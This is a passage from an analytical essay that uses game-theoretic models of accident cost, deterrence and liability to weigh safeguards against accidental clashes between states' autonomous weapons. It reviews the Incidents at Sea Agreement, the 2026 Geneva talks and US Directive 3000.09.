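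Schram offers the Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956 as an example of this reasoning. Although Western intervention was possible, the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops and defeated the revolution within about eight days. The case fits the model, but a government that only wanted to crush a revolt might have done the same.

Accident risk also has two opposite effects on deterrence. To deter a challenge, the defender must be strong enough that the challenger would lose by fighting and that the defender would rather fight than give way. Suppose each side values the disputed thing at 0.8, loses 1 per unit of time in conventional fighting, and would lose 100 in a nuclear war.

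| Accident rate n | Chance of winning needed to discourage the challenger | Chance of winning needed for the defender to be willing to fight | Needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.03 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.07 | 10% | 90% | 90% |

A little danger makes deterrence cheaper because the challenger becomes more reluctant to fight, but more danger makes it more expensive because the challenger knows that the defender is reluctant too. If deterrence requires a 90 per cent chance of winning and the defender cannot afford that, the challenger takes what it wants without a war. Schram finds that this failure is most likely when neither side places a very high value on what is in dispute.

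The findings of Schram's model do not apply directly to an arms race in autonomous weapons. Only the defender can arm in the model, and he says that letting the challenger arm too would sometimes undermine the results. He also leaves for later research whether faster decisions raise the risk of escalation, which is the main worry about weapons that react in a fraction of a second.

### Restraint under shared danger

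The best evidence that a shared danger can restrain rivals is that the great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945. Schram's model supports this. As the risk of accidental nuclear war rises, the two states fight in a narrower range of circumstances, because the defender either deters the challenge or gives way. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil War of 1999, but with restraint. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the West each conceded half of Europe to the other, knowing that the other would resist an attack on it.

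These cases suggest that the prospect of a shared catastrophe can affect decisions. They fit the calculation above, in which the size of the loss matters as long as each side thinks the other might hold back. Nuclear rivals had unusually good reason to think so, since either could destroy the other in retaliation. A state with autonomous drones poses no such threat to its rival unless drone accidents could lead to a much larger war.

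The danger of nuclear war mostly restrained fighting. NATO and the Warsaw Pact still kept their nuclear weapons and spent enormous sums on conventional forces as well. Fear of accidents could have a similarly limited effect on autonomous weapons. It might lead two governments to keep their drones away from each other's forces in peacetime, while both kept buying drones and planned to let them attack without human approval once a war began.

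## Agreements and safeguards that change the accident cost

Governments could take several precautions without giving up autonomous weapons, such as keeping drones away from a rival's forces. Most of these make accidents rarer or less harmful. Other proposals would make the deployer pay for accidents, or give both sides information on how often they happen. These aims can conflict, because a state that expects fewer losses from accidents has less reason to keep human control.

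### Making accidents rarer and less harmful

The yearly accident cost is n × p × (D + e × L), where n is the number of encounters, p the chance that one ends in a mistaken attack, D the direct loss, e the chance of a wider conflict and L the cost of that conflict. Each precaution mainly affects one of these terms.

| Precaution | What it lowers | Accident costs it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Zones closed to autonomous weapons | n | c_T, c_S and c_P |
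| Recognition signals and testing standards | p | c_T, c_S and c_P |
| Stand-down rules between opposing machines | D | Mainly c_P |
| Hotlines | e | c_T, c_S and c_P |

Stand-down rules interrupt the feedback loop between two fleets. When each side answered an attack with 1.2 times as many missiles, one false alarm set off an exchange that grew until the ammunition ran out. If both governments capped replies at 0.8 times the last attack, the side that fired first would launch about 2.8 missiles in all, or 1/(1 − 0.64). Software could also stop replying after two rounds. That would end the exchange even if only one side adopted the rule, because the other side's weapons would have no further attacks to answer. But an enemy who learned of the rule could attack on purpose and wait for the defence to stop firing, so a military might use it on peacetime patrols and switch it off in war.

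CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) suggests a "shoot-second" rule, under which an autonomous weapon fires only if it has been fired at. If every country adopted the rule, none of their weapons should start a fight. But a weapon's software can mistake a glint of sunlight for a launch and return fire for an attack that never happened. The other side's weapons would then really be under fire and could shoot back, so a fight could start with both sides following the rule as they understood it. Waiting for a missile to hit would remove most of this danger. That would mean losing a drone, which a government may accept more readily than the loss of a crewed ship.

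Exclusion zones reduce the number of encounters. In the earlier example, with 100 drones on each side, there was one accidental clash in about 100 days. Keeping half of each fleet out of the other's reach leaves a quarter of the possible pairs, so there would be one clash in about 400 days. CNAS suggests closing demilitarised zones, airliner routes and disputed waters to autonomous weapons. Agreement is hardest in the most dangerous places, since a government that withdraws its drones from disputed territory may seem to be giving up its claim. A rival also can't see whether a drone has a remote pilot, so a zone closed to all armed drones would be easier to police than one closed only to autonomous ones.

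A side could use paint, lights or a radio broadcast to show a rival that it is facing a machine. Such a signal is optional, so a side can fake it, and CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be worse than none. A broadcast also gives away a weapon's position. Signals can also fail. A Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003 even though the aircraft had a transponder to identify it as friendly.

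Common testing standards have a different drawback, which is that a rival that tests its weapons well will have better weapons as well as fewer accidents. CNAS says a state would have to judge whether an erratic or a reliable enemy weapon is the greater danger to it. Testing also makes the state's own weapons more reliable, which lowers c_T and probably raises the temptation g, and both changes make deploying alone more attractive.

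The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline lets a government explain an accident before its rival retaliates, but the government still cannot recall a weapon that has no radio link. CNAS compares this problem to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because they had not yet heard that their governments had signed a peace treaty.

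### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other at close range, and some collided. The two governments began talks in 1967, by CNAS's account, and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It required ships to keep clear of each other and to signal when submarines were exercising nearby. It banned mock attacks by aircraft and prohibited ships from aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's passing ships. The two navies also agreed to inform each other of collisions and other incidents, and their officers met regularly to discuss them.

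CNAS credits the agreement with a "perceived success" in reducing the risk of accidental escalation. It is hard to say how much the rules contributed, because the two governments signed them in the same month as their first major nuclear arms agreements, when relations were already improving. The rules also did not end deliberate confrontations. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, though no shooting followed.

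Later agreements of this type have had mixed results. The United States and China signed two, in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their ships and aircraft continued. India and China fought on their disputed border in 2020 despite several agreements meant to prevent fighting there. But both sides generally followed their agreement not to use firearms, which CNAS thinks probably kept the death toll down.

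CNAS proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near a rival's forces. Under the agreement, governments could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a channel for questions, perhaps with a hotline for incidents in progress. Rivals could check compliance with rules about movement without inspecting the software, because they can watch whether a drone keeps its distance. Rules about when to fire are harder to check, because a rival may see them in operation only once a fight has begun.

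CNAS also discusses an older precedent, maritime prize law, which for centuries governed which ships a captain could attack or seize in wartime, when captains were far from home and couldn't receive new orders. The best rules of this kind enforce themselves. An army that kills prisoners, for instance, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Other rules collapse when technology puts those who obey them at a disadvantage. Prize law required a submarine to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed it to gunfire, and in the First World War the rule gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. A drone that must issue a warning before it fires would be at a similar disadvantage in war, but at much less of one on a patrol where nobody expects to shoot.

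The comparison with 1972 also leaves out the choice of whether to have the weapons at all. Neither navy was considering whether to have warships, so safer encounters benefited both. Two governments that have not yet deployed autonomous weapons might still decide against them, and a promise of safer encounters weakens the case against deployment.

### Making the deployer pay

Compensation moves a loss from one side to the other without changing its size. In the worst of the four cases compared earlier, each side's weapons did damage worth 4 to the other side and none to their owner, so both sides deployed and ended at −5. If each deployer must instead pay for all the damage its weapons do, a side that deploys alone bears the damage of 4 and its rival bears none. When both deploy, the payments cancel and each still bears 4. Deploying alone then brings 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than the 0 from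 keeping human control. Deploying against a deployed rival brings −5, which is worse than the −4 from keeping human control. Human control is now each side's best choice whatever the rival does, even though the weapons are as dangerous as before.

The payments can deter deployment without covering all the damage. If the deployer pays a fraction f of the damage, its cost is 4f, which exceeds the temptation of 3 once f is above 75 per cent. Real payments have been far too small to deter deployment. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims. Even several payments of that size a year would not deter a state whose temptation was $2 billion a year, the illustrative figure used earlier.

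Compensation for clashes between two fleets does not encourage restraint if the fleets are equally at fault. Each side would owe the other the same amount, so the payments would cancel out, and a side deploying alone would owe nothing because it would have no opposing fleet to clash with.

Tan calculates the penalty needed to stop a race that is already under way. If a shared catastrophe costs each side D, its total cost is 2D, so a liability of 2D is enough to close the suicide region, where each side would rather lead even at a loss. In the example with D = 100, an investment cost of 10 and an 80 per cent chance of safe operation, a liability of 200 adds an expected cost of 0.2 × 200 = 40 to leading. A side would then deploy first only if it valued the technology at more than (10 + 40)/0.8 = 62.5, which is also the value at which the expected benefit covers the investment and both sides'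 expected losses. The example sets the value at 20, so neither side would deploy.

Tan notes that this remedy has a weakness, because after an existential disaster there may be nobody left to collect the penalty. This matters less for weapons, since both governments would survive most drone accidents. The harder problem is that no court can make a powerful state pay. A deposit held by a third country would help, but a state confident of its military advantage would have little reason to make one. Tan also proposes sharing the prize to make coming second less disastrous. That would reduce the temptation directly, but a state that has gained a military advantage is unlikely to give part of it to its rival.

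A government could instead declare that it will treat anything a rival's machine does as the rival's deliberate act. The rival could then no longer use malfunction as an excuse, and retaliation would be more likely. In the earlier example, with one unintended engagement every five years, doubling the chance that an engagement leads to a wider war, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250, would raise the yearly cost of deploying alone from about $2 billion to about $4 billion. But unlike compensation, the declaration adds a danger for both sides. If the rival deployed anyway and an accident happened, the government would have to start a war over it or show that it had been bluffing.

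### Giving both sides the same estimate

Publishing incident reports might help rivals who would both hold back if they agreed on how dangerous the weapons are. In the earlier example, where each side had a slightly inaccurate private estimate, both deployed when the accident cost was between 3 and 4, although mutual human control would have been stable if they had shared an exact figure.

But shared knowledge can also weaken restraint in this model. When the accident cost was between 4 and 5, private doubts had led both sides to hold back. Once both know the exact cost, mutual deployment becomes stable in that range too, and two governments that expect the worst of each other may both deploy. Publication can also show that the weapons are safer than people feared. A government should therefore not assume that openness leads to restraint.

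States are likely to publish selectively, reporting a rival's accidents and concealing their own. The private meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement are a more promising model than public reporting. CNAS argues that officers talking privately are under less pressure to save face and can ask detailed questions. Two militaries could compare records of near misses without admitting anything in public. If each had 1,000 encounters without a mistake, pooling them would halve the highest error rate consistent with the record, from about 0.3 to 0.15 per cent. This requires weapons similar enough to count together, and weapons that run different software may not be.

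### When safer weapons make restraint harder

In the running example, any deployment imposes an accident cost of 4 on each side. Mutual human control gives each side 0, mutual deployment gives each −5, and both outcomes are stable. If an incidents agreement halves the accident cost to 2, deploying alone brings 3 − 2 = 1, which is better than 0, so the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides then deploy and get −3. Each is 2 better off if both would have deployed without the agreement, but 3 worse off if both would have kept human control.

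The value of the agreement depends on how likely restraint was without it. Let q be the chance that both sides would have held back, and suppose that otherwise both would have deployed. The agreement then changes each side's payoff by 2(1 − q) − 3q, or 2 − 5q, on average, so it helps both sides if q is below 40 per cent and harms them above that. An agreement that eliminated accidents would leave both sides at −1 and help them as long as q was below 80 per cent. A half-effective agreement is therefore riskier to sign when there is a fair chance of restraint.

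Halving a much larger accident cost, from 12 to 6, is safer because mutual human control remains stable. However, the confidence each side needs in its rival rises from 25 to 50 per cent.

Rules that apply only when two autonomous fleets meet do not change c_T, so they cannot make mutual human control unstable, but they can still leave both sides worse off. In the game of chicken where clashes cost 5, each side averaged −2.4 when both chose at random. If a stand-down rule halved the clash cost to 2.5, both sides would deploy for certain and each would get −3.5. The rule would have to bring the clash cost below 1.4 for mutual deployment to be better for each side than choosing at random was.

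Liability can fix much of this problem. Suppose the agreement halves the shared cost to 2 and also makes a side that deploys alone compensate its rival for the rival's loss. Deploying alone then has an accident cost of 2 + 2 = 4, the same as before the agreement, while each side still loses only 2 if both deploy.

| | Mutual human control stable? | Payoff if both deploy | Confidence needed to hold back |
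|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of 4 | Yes | −5 | 75% |
| Cost cut to 2 | No | −3 | None is enough |
| Cost cut to 2, and a lone deployer pays for its rival's loss | Yes | −3 | 50% |

The combination is better than the original position in both respects, but it depends on payment, which is the hardest part to enforce. A government that signed the safety rules and later refused to pay would leave its rival in the position shown in the middle row.

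CNAS leans towards making the weapons safer, because it believes that militaries are adopting AI much as they adopted computers and that all of them want to avoid accidental war. It presents its proposals as ideas for study, without endorsing any outright. Tan recommends raising the cost of unsafe deployment. Campaigners for a treaty, such as the coalition Stop Killer Robots, want binding limits on the weapons, mainly to protect civilians. None of them wants to leave weapons dangerous in order to frighten governments into restraint. That would be an odd policy, because most of the people killed in the accidents would not be those who made the decision.

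Russia and Ukraine are already testing drones that choose their own targets, so the chance that both will hold back looks far below 40 per cent, and safer weapons would be a clear gain. The gain is less certain for the United States and China, whose forces meet in peacetime and have time to ask for approval before firing.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts, includes several of the precautions discussed above. Under the draft, states would limit how long a weapon operates, where it operates and how many attacks it makes, and would ensure that someone can deactivate it or that it can disable itself. They would also test weapons under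 realistic conditions and use training and clear controls to reduce unintended engagements.

Each state would carry out these duties on its own. The draft has no rule for what two rivals' weapons should do when they meet, and no hotline or exchange of incident reports. It requires states to investigate incidents internally, but only those that may involve violations of the laws of war. Many mistaken clashes between drone swarms would not meet that condition, nor would most friendly fire. The draft also says that states cannot transfer responsibility to machines, but it does not provide for compensation.

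The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair's remarks in a United Nations (2026) meeting transcript. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia had earlier secured the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), an account of the same investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that they also deleted requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The deletions weakened both approaches, since reliability reduces accidents and human review is a form of human control.

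In November the member states met in Geneva to decide what to do next. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a blog post summarising the Guardian's coverage. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), at about two in the morning on 21 November the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the reference to prohibitions had been removed and "negotiate" had been replaced with the weaker "elaborate".

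The negotiating countries gave themselves two years and left open whether the result would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". Because the next stage also works by consensus, either the United States or Russia can block a binding text again.

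China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But a paper it submitted in 2022 defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch and that change their own behaviour by learning. Few weapons would meet that description. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia could not be recalled because it had no antenna, but it does not appear to have learned anything in flight.

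### American policy and the 2023 declaration

The main American policy on unintended engagements is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that it aims "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could cause such engagements. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive requires senior officials to review new weapons, and testers to show that the weapons work against opponents who adapt. Such tests may reveal how an American drone reacts to an imagined enemy drone, but they do not involve the enemy, and the directive has no provision for rivals to adopt matching rules.

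The Pentagon is revising the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave it 90 days to do so and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and 谭 noted that the government had not published a new version by late that month. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what would make up for any cuts to testing. If weapons reach units with less testing, c_T will probably rise. In principle this strengthens the case for restraint, but a government that has already decided to deploy will have more accidents.

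In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has joined. Under it, states should test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like the directive and the UN experts' draft, it covers accidents with each state's own weapons and has no procedure for a clash between two states' weapons.

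An agreement between two states could also supply one, without a treaty among 128. The United States and the Soviet Union were the only parties to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, cited it as an example when he called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI.
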